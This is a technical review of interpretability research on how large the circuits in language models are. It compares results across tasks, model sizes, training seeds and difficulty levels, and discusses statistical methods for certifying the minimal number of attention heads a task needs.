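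The copy and repeat circuits look partly nested. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time when given copying prompts, but the copy circuit could not repeat strings. After copying a string, a model must either stop or start again, and some of the repeat circuit's extra coordinates may carry the information that determines which. The repeat circuit may also be larger because it has to get twice as many symbols right.

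Prepending is harder to compare with copying. Mondorf and colleagues chose the training settings for each operation by random search, which gave operations on two strings, such as prepending, a penalty ten times weaker than operations on one. In the table, weakening the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.00001 made the copy circuit 1.2 times larger and the repeat circuit 1.6 times larger. If the prepend circuit changed by the same factor as the repeat circuit, it would have about 24% of the coordinates at the stronger penalty, not far above the 19.9% for repeating.

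All four operations on two strings had the same penalty, so differences in their circuit sizes are easier to trust. But the model had learned prepending and appending least well, with 83% and 85% accuracy, compared with at least 94% for every other operation. Their circuits may be large because the model computes them inefficiently, or because these operations produce longer outputs than the ones that remove a string.

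Removing the first of two strings and removing the second are more closely matched tasks. Each leaves one string, and the model does both well, with 97.5% and 99.9% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the model can remove the second string by copying from the beginning and stopping at the comma, whereas removing the first probably takes more complex processing. This is plausibly a case where a more complicated procedure has a larger circuit, although the masks for the two operations were trained with different learning rates.

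Using zero ablation instead of mean ablation barely changed the order of operations by circuit size; only swapping and reversing changed places. Five training runs for prepending with different random seeds gave exactly the same circuit, but they all started from the same mask values, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Chen and colleagues (2026) found many different circuits for IOI by penalizing overlap between circuits, and these five runs don't test whether prepending also has many.

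### Larger models

Circuit size for the same task also differs between models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that larger Pythia models tend to have larger circuits. They also found that a circuit's size could change considerably during training while the model kept using the same procedure.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to show the opposite. Its circuits took up 29% to 32% of the edges in Pythia-70m, the smallest model, but only 2.5% to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4b, which has 20 times as many parameters. The two findings are compatible because one is a number of units and the other is a fraction of the graph, which grows very quickly with model size.

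The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Pythia-70m has 6 layers of 8 heads and Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16. With edges counted in the usual way, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Pythia-70m | Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 54 | 408 |
| Edges in the graph | about 3,600 | about 231,000 |
| Fraction in the circuit | 29–32% | 2.5–3.2% |
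| Edges in the circuit | about 1,000–1,100 | about 5,800–7,400 |
| Circuit edges per component in the model | 19–21 | 14–18 |

The larger model's circuit has five to seven times as many edges, but its graph has about 65 times as many, so the fraction of edges in the circuit is about a tenth of the smaller model's. The last row suggests that a circuit may need roughly the same number of edges for each component in the model. If so, the circuit's edge count grows in proportion to the number of components, while the graph's grows with the square of that number. The fraction then shrinks even though the larger model doesn't use fewer parts for the task.

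The fraction of the model that a task uses differs about tenfold between these two Pythia models, which is more than the fourfold difference between agreement and coloured objects. The variation between models also limits the claim that tasks use no more than 5% of a model. A figure such as 3% of the edges means little without the size of the graph.

Hanna and colleagues average over graphs of very different sizes. Counted the same way, Gemma-2-2B has about 74,000 edges and Llama-3 8B about 1.6 million. A circuit with 0.71% of the edges would have about 530 in Gemma and 11,300 in Llama. At 3%, the Llama circuit would have 48,000 edges, more than the whole graph of GPT-2 small.

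### Parameters and architecture

The fraction of edges in a circuit does not fall with model size in every family. In the table from Kisako and colleagues, 2.5% of the edges gave a faithfulness of 0.61 on arithmetic in digits in two of the three Qwen3 models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The smaller model has 28 layers of 16 heads and the larger has 36 layers of 32, so the circuit contained about 7,900 edges in the smaller model and about 50,600 in the larger, more than six times as many.

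Qwen3-8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but the same number of layers and heads, so the two models have the same graph. Doubling the parameters made little difference to how concentrated most tasks were. On nine of the ten tasks, the faithfulness of the two models' 2.5% circuits differed by no more than 0.06. The exception was naming a category, where faithfulness rose from 0.74 in Qwen3-4B to 0.94 in Qwen3-8B.

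Models with similar parameter counts can differ much more. Gemma-2-2B is close in size to Qwen3-1.7B but has only 8 heads per layer. With 2.5% of the edges, faithfulness on arithmetic in digits was 0.41 for Gemma and 0.61 for Qwen, while on parsing a sentence it was 1.26 for Gemma and 0.51 for Qwen. On these tasks, a model's architecture and training seem to matter more than its parameter count. The comparison can't separate the effect of fewer heads from that of different training data. Gemma was also less accurate at the arithmetic, answering 67% of problems correctly compared with 82% for Qwen.

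## Whether making a task harder enlarges its circuit

Agreement and arithmetic differ in many ways besides difficulty, so their circuit sizes are weak evidence of how difficulty affects size. A more direct test would be to make one task harder in steps and measure the circuit at each step. Mondorf and colleagues came close when they compared copying a string with repeating it, and found that the harder operation had the larger circuit. Other researchers have varied difficulty in finer steps, but they fixed the circuit size in advance or measured something other than circuits.

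### What makes a task harder

Difficulty can be defined by the structure of the problem. Adding three numbers takes more operations than adding two. In max(3, min(7, 4, 9)), the min has to be computed before the max, so deeper nesting means a longer chain of dependent steps. A prompt that places eight objects in eight boxes has more entities to distinguish than one that places two objects in two boxes. A question that combines two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", takes more reasoning steps than a question about one fact.

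Another definition counts a task as harder if the model gets it wrong more often. The two definitions can rank tasks differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, told models which object was in each of several lettered boxes, then asked them to name the object in one. Qwen2.5-7B was right 68% of the time with two boxes and 98% with five. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave the small model phi-1.5 Boolean expressions made only of "not", "True" and "False". Adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40%, although they change neither the answer nor the number of operations. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a task requires.

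### Why more steps might need more units

A transformer runs its layers once, in order, for each token. Suppose a model has to add 4, 7 and 5 before it writes the next token, and units in layer 10 compute 4 + 7 = 11. Those units can't run again before the next token, so units in a later layer have to add the 5. If each addition takes 50 units, two additions take 100, and the circuit grows with every step.

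This argument covers only steps that depend on each other's results. A component runs at every token position, and most researchers count it once no matter how many positions it works at. A head that links an object to its box can do this for eight boxes as well as it does for two, so the circuit need not grow when boxes are added.

A model may also skip steps. If it has learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, it can answer the two-step question about the state capital in one step. On problems beyond its ability, it may guess, and the circuit for guessing could be smaller than the circuit for solving an easier problem.

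A model can also handle a harder task by writing out its reasoning, which takes more tokens instead of more units. Once it has written "4 + 7 = 11", it makes a new pass through all its layers to produce the next token, so the 50 units that did the first addition can also do the second.

### From two entities to eight

Rai and colleagues built easier and harder versions of four tasks. In the harder version of IOI, three people go to the store, two of them give a drink, and the model has to name the third. The entity binding task uses two to eight boxes. The addition problems have two or three numbers, and the shorter and longer problems often have the same answer, as in 10 + 50 and 10 + 30 + 20. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeating list of names, and in the harder versions the most recent name alone does not determine the next one.

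They found a separate circuit for each level with EAP-IG and measured its faithfulness. Their curves over circuit size follow only the easiest level's circuit, so they do not give the size that each level needs. For every level's own circuit, however, Rai and colleagues report faithfulness at 5% of the edges:

| Task and level | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, two people | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
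| IOI, three people | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Binding, 2 boxes | – | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Binding, 3 boxes | – | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Binding, 4 boxes | – | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Binding, 5 boxes | – | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Binding, 6 boxes | – | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Binding, 7 boxes | – | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Binding, 8 boxes | – | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Addition, two numbers | – | – | 0.93 |
| Addition, three numbers | – | – | 0.90 |
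| Sequence, easiest | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Sequence, middle | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Sequence, hardest | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

If harder levels needed larger circuits, a circuit fixed at 5% of the model's edges should recover less of its performance as the level rises, so faithfulness should fall. On IOI, faithfulness falls in GPT-2 and Qwen but rises in Llama. On sequence completion, it rises or holds steady in all three models, even though their accuracy drops (from 100% to 65% in GPT-2). On binding, it shows no steady trend. To reach 85% faithfulness, Llama appears to need more than 5% of its edges for two boxes but at most 5% for eight, the opposite of what the argument from steps predicts.

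The drop in GPT-2 may partly reflect a poor search. The circuit found on three-person sentences scores 0.56 on them, but a circuit found on two-person sentences that name the giver first scores 0.68 on the same three-person sentences. This better circuit scores 0.85 on the full set of two-person sentences, so it still shows some drop. GPT-2 gets only 61% of three-person sentences right, so it is hard to tell whether the drop comes from the extra person or from GPT-2's poor accuracy.

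The small difference on addition is also hard to interpret because five percent of Llama's edges, about 80,000, may be far more than either level needs. If adding two numbers took 5,000 edges and adding three took 20,000, both circuits would fit easily within the 80,000 and score about the same.

Rai and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other levels. In Llama, the three-person circuit scores 0.98 on two-person sentences, while the two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person ones. The harder task evidently depends on some edges that the easier one doesn't need. This is consistent with a growing circuit, but the two circuits have the same number of edges by design, so the result doesn't show that the harder task needs more edges.

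Some of the differences between levels may come from where the answer appears in the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt always has the same length and lists eight boxes, and only the position of the box in question changes. In Qwen, the circuit for the last box scores 0.93 on questions about that box, while the circuit for the first box scores 0.27 on the same questions. If a study adds boxes without controlling which one the question is about, an effect of position could therefore look like an effect of complexity.

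### Adding longer numbers

Two studies of Gemma-2-2B made addition harder by lengthening the numbers from one to eight digits each, which gives 64 kinds of sum. Sun reports that accuracy falls from 95% for two one-digit numbers to 22% for two eight-digit ones. Accuracy is only 3% for an eight-digit number plus a six-digit one, even though the second number is shorter. The model seems to line up numbers of equal length more easily.

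Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, patched each attention head in turn and took the top 10% of heads as the circuit for each kind of sum. The important heads looked spread out across the model when the two multi-digit numbers had different lengths, but were more concentrated in layers 14 to 17 when the lengths were equal. This is their closest result to a circuit that widens with difficulty. But the result for different lengths pools 42 kinds of problem, compared with eight for equal lengths. It would look spread out even if each kind used a compact but slightly different set of heads. Sun and colleagues also left the MLP blocks free to recompute their outputs, so their method would not detect any growth there.

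The later study by Sun scored all roughly 79,000 edges for each kind of sum, then measured how similarly each pair of kinds ranked them. When Sun linked kinds whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, the 64 kinds formed about five groups. The groups depend more on how the lengths of the two added numbers compare than on the total number of digits. For example, 7 + 7 digits and 8 + 8 digits are in the same group, but 8 + 1 and 8 + 2 are in different groups. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds form a single group, so they have a good deal in common.

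Adding digits therefore seems to change which edges matter, sometimes abruptly, and Gemma does not simply repeat one procedure for longer numbers. The correlations cannot show whether the circuit also grows. Most of the 79,000 edges probably lie outside any circuit, so the correlation depends heavily on how the method orders unimportant edges. The circuits Sun did draw cannot show growth either, because each was fixed at the 200 components that scored highest for that kind of sum.

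### Do harder problems use more layers?

If dependent steps need successive layers, harder problems should engage later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama and Qwen models. They skipped one layer at a time for the tokens before some point in the text, and measured how much this changed the computation at later tokens. With e_l for the effect of skipping layer l, they defined

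depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. It rises if later layers matter more.

The score did not rise with the difficulty level of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question combined. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples per level, but other tests gave similar results. In one arithmetic problem, Llama-3.1-8B used every number in the expression until about the middle of the network. If it had worked through the steps in order, the numbers for later steps should have stayed relevant for longer.

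A circuit can grow even if its depth score stays flat. If a harder problem engaged twice as many neurons in every layer and all four effects doubled, the score would still be 2. The score also leaves out work that affects only the current token, such as the last computation before a one-word answer. Llama-3.1-8B does sometimes combine steps, since Arora and colleagues changed its answer to the Dallas question by suppressing its "Texas" neurons.

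Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures is the layer at which the model switches from mostly erasing information in the residual stream to strengthening it. They compared this layer across three tasks: choosing the ending of an everyday description, grade-school mathematics, and a high-school mathematics contest. In the 14-billion-parameter base model, which has 48 layers, the switch comes at layer 27 for the everyday descriptions and layer 30 for both mathematics tasks.

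Hu and colleagues conclude that harder tasks do not use more depth. In five of the six larger models they tested, the change comes three to five layers later for grade-school mathematics than for everyday descriptions, but it does not come consistently later for the contest problems. The small shift could be due to the mathematical text rather than the difficulty. Their other measures are less stable. By one of them, the change comes at layers 20, 1 and 24 for the three tasks in a single model.

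They also tested models trained to write long chains of reasoning. These models solve harder problems than the models they came from but do not use more depth per token, as one would expect if writing out steps lets a model reuse the same layers. Sun found that when two larger models wrote out their reasoning on sports questions, their edge scores became more similar across random subsets of the data. This also fits reuse of the same units, but the questions were not graded by difficulty and Sun did not measure circuit size.

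Fixed depth may result from training on general text rather than from a limit of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a problem used deeper layers in the four examples they checked. Training an existing Llama model further on the same kind of data did not produce this effect in most cases.

### Harder inputs and sparser activations

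The claim that complex tasks engage more of activation space might suggest that activations spread out on harder inputs. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found the opposite in the last hidden state, which is the residual stream after the final layer at the last token. Their main measure, top-k energy, is the share of the squared activation in the largest k% of coordinates:

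top-k energy = Σ h_i² over the largest k% / Σ h_i² over all

For the activations (2, 2, 2, 0), the top 25% is one coordinate, which has 4/12, or 33%, of the energy. For (3, 1, 1, 1), the top coordinate has 9/12, or 75%, so the second state is sparser by this measure.

The last hidden state became sparser as mathematics problems got harder, as prompts got longer, and when the prompt contradicted what the model knew. It also became sparser when Jin and colleagues raised the number of answer options from 10 to 15 and then 20 without changing the question. The trend is clear in averages over many examples but noisy in individual ones. Some differences are small. Contradictions, for example, raised the energy in the top 5% of coordinates by about 0.06.

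These results do not show that harder tasks have smaller circuits, because top-k energy measures how large activations are, not whether the task depends on them. The number of coordinates can also change in the opposite direction from the number of units. For example, if 20 more neurons all add to the same coordinate, more neurons contribute but the final state is more concentrated. The effect also appears mostly in the last layers, while a circuit can run through all of them.

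Jin and colleagues link sparsity to unfamiliarity. In a small model they trained from scratch, activations first became more concentrated, then spread out again as the model mastered its data. A sparse final state may therefore indicate an input the model has not learned to handle well, whether or not the input requires many steps.

A test that removes activations comes closer to measuring circuit size. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of activations a model can lose without performing worse varies between tasks and tends to be higher in larger models. Applying such a test to easier and harder versions of one task would show whether the model can lose a smaller share on the harder ones.

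### Information and minimum model size

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, tried to measure how much a model computes by how much new information it stores. They inserted a layer that compresses each hidden state into a short code and predicts that code from the earlier ones. The gap between the prediction and the actual code, which they call the PHi loss, measures the information the model added at that token.

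They tested the measure on strings generated by random automata. An automaton here is a set of states joined by arrows, and following an arrow outputs a token. The model has to work out the automaton from examples. For n states, m arrows and v tokens chosen from a vocabulary of V, the complexity of the automaton in bits is

C = log₂(V choose v) + m (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

Apart from the choice of tokens, an automaton with 4 states, 8 arrows and 4 tokens takes 8 × (4 + 2) = 48 bits to describe. With 8 states and 16 arrows, it takes 128 bits. This measure of task complexity is exact and does not depend on how well the model performs.

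After controlling for how hard the tokens were to predict, Herrmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the PHi loss and the complexity of the automaton. For competition mathematics in Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation with difficulty level was only 0.079, which accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The loss also rises when a random string appears twice, because the model has to store the string to predict the second copy. A single copying head could handle strings of any length, so the information a model stores can grow while the number of units stays the same.

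*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) measures how large a model has to be to learn a task at all. The researchers trained tiny transformers on nested expressions and recorded the size at which accuracy reached 80% of its eventual level. Addition with wraparound, where 7 + 5 gives 2 if the numbers stop at 9, needed about ten times as many parameters as finding a maximum.

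The smallest model that can learn a task depends on what else the model has learned. Models that first learned to compute the maximum and median could learn addition at a seventh of the size otherwise needed, apparently because they had learned the order of the numbers. When Both and colleagues scrambled the addition table so that order no longer helped, training on maximum and median at the same time made the scrambled task harder to learn. Two language models with different training data might likewise need circuits of different sizes for the same sum.

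If a small model can add, a network of its size is enough for addition, but a larger model may use more units than it needs. These models also avoid growth in both of the ways described earlier. They write out the result of each inner expression, and most of them apply one block of units four times in a row, so extra steps don't have to use extra units.

### How to test it fairly

A fair test would vary the number of steps and keep everything else as constant as possible. One suitable prompt lists two chains of assignments in shuffled order, such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b, d = c, p = 2, q = p, r = q, s = r", then asks for the value of one letter. Asking about "a" takes one lookup, and asking about "d" takes four. The prompts have the same length, and the answer is always 7 or 2. For any number of steps, swapping 7 and 2 gives the corrupted prompt, and the score is the logit of the correct number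 minus the logit of the other number.

The model should answer almost every prompt correctly at every level of difficulty. Keeping only the prompts it gets right is a weaker solution, because the remaining four-step prompts may be unusually easy or have a shortcut. Researchers can check for shortcuts by changing a link in the middle. If "c = b" becomes "c = q", the answer for "d" should change from 7 to 2. They should also vary the position of the relevant assignments without changing the number of steps, to see how much position alone changes circuit size.

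At each level of difficulty, researchers would measure faithfulness at many closely spaced circuit sizes and compare the whole curves. They should also check that a learned mask ranks the levels by circuit size in the same order as EAP-IG, because EAP-IG relies on gradients and may rank edges less accurately when more steps lie between them and the answer.

Several training runs are necessary because a single model may have learned an unusual solution. If difficulty had no effect, the circuit sizes for four difficulty levels would still have a 1 in 24 chance of coming out in increasing order. The chance of this happening in both of two independent runs is 1 in 576.

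Researchers can check whether the method itself creates growth by testing it on models whose circuits are known. They can build these by compiling programs into the weights of small transformers, as in the toy models that Conmy and colleagues used. The measured size should rise by the known number of units in a model where each extra lookup uses its own units, and stay flat in a model where all difficulty levels use the same units. If it rises in the second model too, a similar rise in a language model would not be evidence that harder tasks engage more units.

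## What a finite experiment can establish about circuit size

A reported circuit size can be wrong even in a carefully matched comparison. Researchers estimate a circuit's score from a limited number of prompts, so the circuit may have scored well by chance. The search also returns only one circuit and may have missed a smaller one. Statistical tests handle the sampling problem fairly easily. Ruling out a smaller circuit is much harder, and researchers have done it only for very small sets of attention heads.

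### Testing six known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits. One, equivalence, requires the circuit to outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60%). Another, independence, requires the score after removing the circuit to be statistically independent of the full model's score on the same prompt.

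The minimality test requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than an edge that does nothing. To measure how much a useless edge matters, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from those paths. A circuit edge passes if removing it changes the score more than removing a random edge does in about 90% of cases. The circuit fails if any of its edges fails.

Two of the circuits belong to toy transformers compiled from known programs. Two others come from small models without MLP blocks. One is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the other is the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small.

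| Circuit | Prompts where it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | identical scores | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring 1% below the model on every prompt fails, because it never outscores the model. The docstring circuit's pass on the minimality test is doubtful, because an appendix to the same study reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges mattered more than the random edges.

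Minimality bears most directly on size. When Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first, they could drop about a fifth of the IOI circuit and half of the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. They used the 262-edge version of Greater-Than, so about 130 edges would have been nearly as faithful. Still, neither circuit is an arbitrary set of edges, since both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

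Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no clear failure. A poor circuit could pass if the researcher tested too few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, instead puts an interval around a circuit's score. The interval remains valid even if the researcher checks the result repeatedly and stops once it looks convincing. Ordinary intervals don't remain valid in that case, because someone who checks after every 100 prompts has many chances to stop when the result looks good by luck. But an accurate score for one circuit doesn't show whether a smaller circuit would do as well.

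### Moving an answer from one prompt to another

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests claims about circuit size. Its basic experiment is an interchange intervention, which tries to move an answer from a donor prompt to a base prompt. The base prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".

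They run the model on the donor prompt and save the output of each attention head at the last token. They then run it on the base prompt, but give a chosen set of heads their saved outputs. The intervention succeeds if the model now gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". The success rate μ_S of a set S is the share of prompt pairs on which this works, and the circuit size is

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

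This is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ, usually 90%.

M is much smaller than the circuit sizes in most other studies. For IOI in GPT-2 small, M is three, while Wang and colleagues listed 26 heads. The three heads are among the four that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The set can omit the name movers, because they run after the swap and respond to the new signal. It can also omit the heads that detect the repetition, because the donor outputs already contain their results. M excludes MLP blocks, however much they contribute. M therefore measures how many heads carry the answer at the last token, which is only one stage of the computation.

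### Why the size jumps

For GPT-2 small, He et al. tried every subset of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tried each of the model's 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

| Heads in the set, at most | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best success rate | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% | 99.7% |

At a threshold of 90%, the size is exactly three on these prompts. If a little more training lowered the three heads' score from 90.5% to 89.9%, the size would become four, though the model would have hardly changed. Accuracy might not change at all, because it measures whether the intact model gives the right name, not how much each head contributes.

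Jumps like this happen in practice. He and colleagues followed another model with the same architecture over the second half of its training. At five checkpoints, the best pair of heads succeeded on 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of prompt pairs. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size goes from two to three and back to two, while accuracy stays between 98.5% and 99.2%. With a threshold of 90%, the circuit size stays at two. The size of circuits made of edges is also sensitive to the threshold, as in Elimadi's two models.

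### Ten training runs of one model

Two models can also differ in circuit size without being close to a threshold. The clearest evidence comes from Pythia-160m, which has 144 heads and exists in ten versions that differ only in their random training seed. He and colleagues tested each version on 1,000 prompt pairs per task. The sizes below are for a threshold of 90%, and for the last three tasks they are the smallest a search found.

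| Run | IOI accuracy | Best single head on IOI | IOI | Subject–verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 3 to 5 | 4 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 | 3 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | 2 | 3 | over 12 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 | 4 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
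| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 | 2 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 | over 12 |

The IOI sizes are exact for these prompts in nine runs. In the original run, no pair of heads is enough and the smallest sufficient set found has five, so the true size could be three, four or five. The runs with seeds 2 and 5 have accuracies within a point of each other, but one head alone produces the answer almost every time with seed 2, while the best head with seed 5 does so less than a quarter of the time.

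Some of these differences depend on the threshold. With seed 9, one head reaches 88.9%, so a threshold of 88% would reduce the circuit from two heads to one. But no reasonable threshold would make seeds 2 and 5 alike.

This variation is a problem when comparing tasks in a single model. IOI takes fewer heads than subject–verb agreement in five runs, the same number in three, and more in at least one, the run with seed 5. In the original run, we can't tell which task takes fewer heads, because the IOI size isn't known exactly. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported any of the three results.

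Induction differs from the other three tasks in every run, since the search never found a set of fewer than twelve heads for it. The task only requires the model to repeat the word that followed the same word earlier, so it is hardly the most complex of the four. Perhaps many heads copy the word in parallel, and when a few are swapped, the rest still push the output toward the old answer. The search may also have missed a smaller set, because it considered only 24 heads and sets of at most 12.

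Hanna and colleagues (2025) found a different order of tasks in larger models, where IOI had a large circuit and the two grammatical tasks had small ones. They counted edges throughout the model. A task can involve a lot of computation at earlier tokens but need only one or two heads to carry the result at the last token.

The number of carriers also changes during training. In the original run, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times. Seven of those changes were between one head and more than one. A faulty search cannot explain those seven, because He and colleagues tested each head on its own at every checkpoint.

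### Reading a size off too few prompts

The success rates in these tables are exact for the prompts tested. Researchers usually want a claim about all prompts of a certain kind, but they have only a sample. With 100 prompts, the estimate for a set of components that succeeds 90% of the time is typically off by about three percentage points. Trying hundreds of sets increases the error for the one that scores best, because its high score is often partly due to chance.

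He and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false claim. In GPT-2 small and five similar models, they set the threshold half a point above the best set's true success rate, so that no set of that size met it. The highest estimated success rate still exceeded the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The ten Pythia runs included tests of 855 claims that one fewer head would be enough. Each claim was false for every set of heads the search had proposed, but samples of 100 prompts still supported the claims 12% of the time. This rose to 38% when the best set fell short of the threshold by at most two points. The search's own estimates, based on 256 prompt pairs, supported 151 of the 855 claims.

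### What a reliable claim costs

To limit such errors, He and colleagues use a "certificate", a rule for when to stop testing and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the chance of ever asserting it is at most 5%. The rule works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that each intervention will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly 90%. If the true rate is 90% or lower, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 at any point is good evidence that the rate is above 90%.

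The gambler gains slowly if the true rate is only a little above 90%. For a set with success rate μ, the average gain per intervention, measured as the logarithm of the money, can be at most

D = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)) ≈ (μ − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ))

Reaching $20 takes a total gain of log 20, or about 3, so a certificate needs at least 3/D interventions on average. With τ at 90%, that is about 5,400 interventions if the gap between μ and τ is one percentage point. Halving the gap quadruples the minimum to about 21,600.

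The square comes from sampling noise. To tell whether a success rate is above or below the threshold, a researcher needs an estimate whose error is smaller than the gap between the two. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a gap half as large takes four times as many trials.

GPT-2 small's best set of three heads has a success rate only half a point above 90%, and certifying it took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In one of the similar models, the best pair of heads succeeds 96.3% of the time, and certifying it took a median of 528 interventions. The first result required 178 times as many interventions as the second, though both models solve IOI more than 99% of the time.

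A few difficult claims can take up most of the testing in a study of many models. If gaps are spread evenly near zero, quadrupling the testing for every claim only halves the share of claims left undecided. Among 1,199 true claims about the Pythia runs, the 1% that needed the most testing accounted for 54% of the minimum testing needed for all of them.

The gambler also has to decide which sets to bet on. He puts half of the starting money on the set the search ranked first, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third, and so on. If the first set is good enough, its stake has to grow 40-fold, instead of the 20-fold needed if it held all the money. This takes about a quarter longer. The search can use any method and can even be wrong, because the bets on a set use only prompts drawn after the search proposed it. In the Pythia runs, the 855 false claims were certified in only 0.1% of trials.

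### "At most three" and "no fewer than three"

Researchers can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that beats the threshold, but to show that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every individual head and every pair.

Certifying that a set of heads carries the answer takes far fewer interventions than ruling out every smaller set. Qwen2.5-3B has 576 heads. On the task of naming a country's capital, it took 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads carries the answer. Ruling out all single heads took 1,152, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took 331,456.

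That is only about two interventions per pair. A pair that would succeed 90% of the time has a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, so testing this many pairs might wrongly reject a few good ones. But a researcher would wrongly conclude that no pair is enough only after rejecting every good pair, and the chance of wrongly rejecting any particular good pair is at most 5%, however many bad pairs there are.

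Triples are much harder to test. Qwen2.5-3B has 31.7 million of them, so two interventions on each would total 63 million. He and colleagues stopped at pairs, so they can certify exact sizes only up to three.

### Certified sizes in seven models

The experiments applied the method to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), naming capitals, and answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. For every claim, the candidate sets and a predicted cost were recorded before testing began on freshly drawn prompts.

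*How Much of a Neural Network Does a Task Use?* tested 223 claims that some set of at most k heads is enough for a task, and certified 220 of them using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The other three claims all used a 98% threshold in the smallest model. The sets tested most for those claims succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, which was so close to the threshold that even 200,000 interventions were not enough to certify them.

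These are the certified sizes at a threshold of 90%. A range means the proven minimum and maximum differ, and a dash means the study reports no audit for that task.

| Model | Heads in the model | Naming capitals | Multiple choice | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 480 | 3–5 | – | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 3 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 2 | 3 | 3–5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 768 | 2–6 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
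| Granite 3.1 2B | 1,280 | – | – | 2–4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 3 | 3–4 | 3–6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | – | – | 2–7 |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how many heads a model needs for a task. Naming capitals takes exactly two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and exactly three in the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models, although all three models are right at least 99.9% of the time. The 1.5B model also needs one head fewer than the other two at thresholds of 50% and 95%, so the difference is not due to one model narrowly missing a threshold. It has the same number of heads as the 0.5B model, so a difference in the total cannot explain the result.

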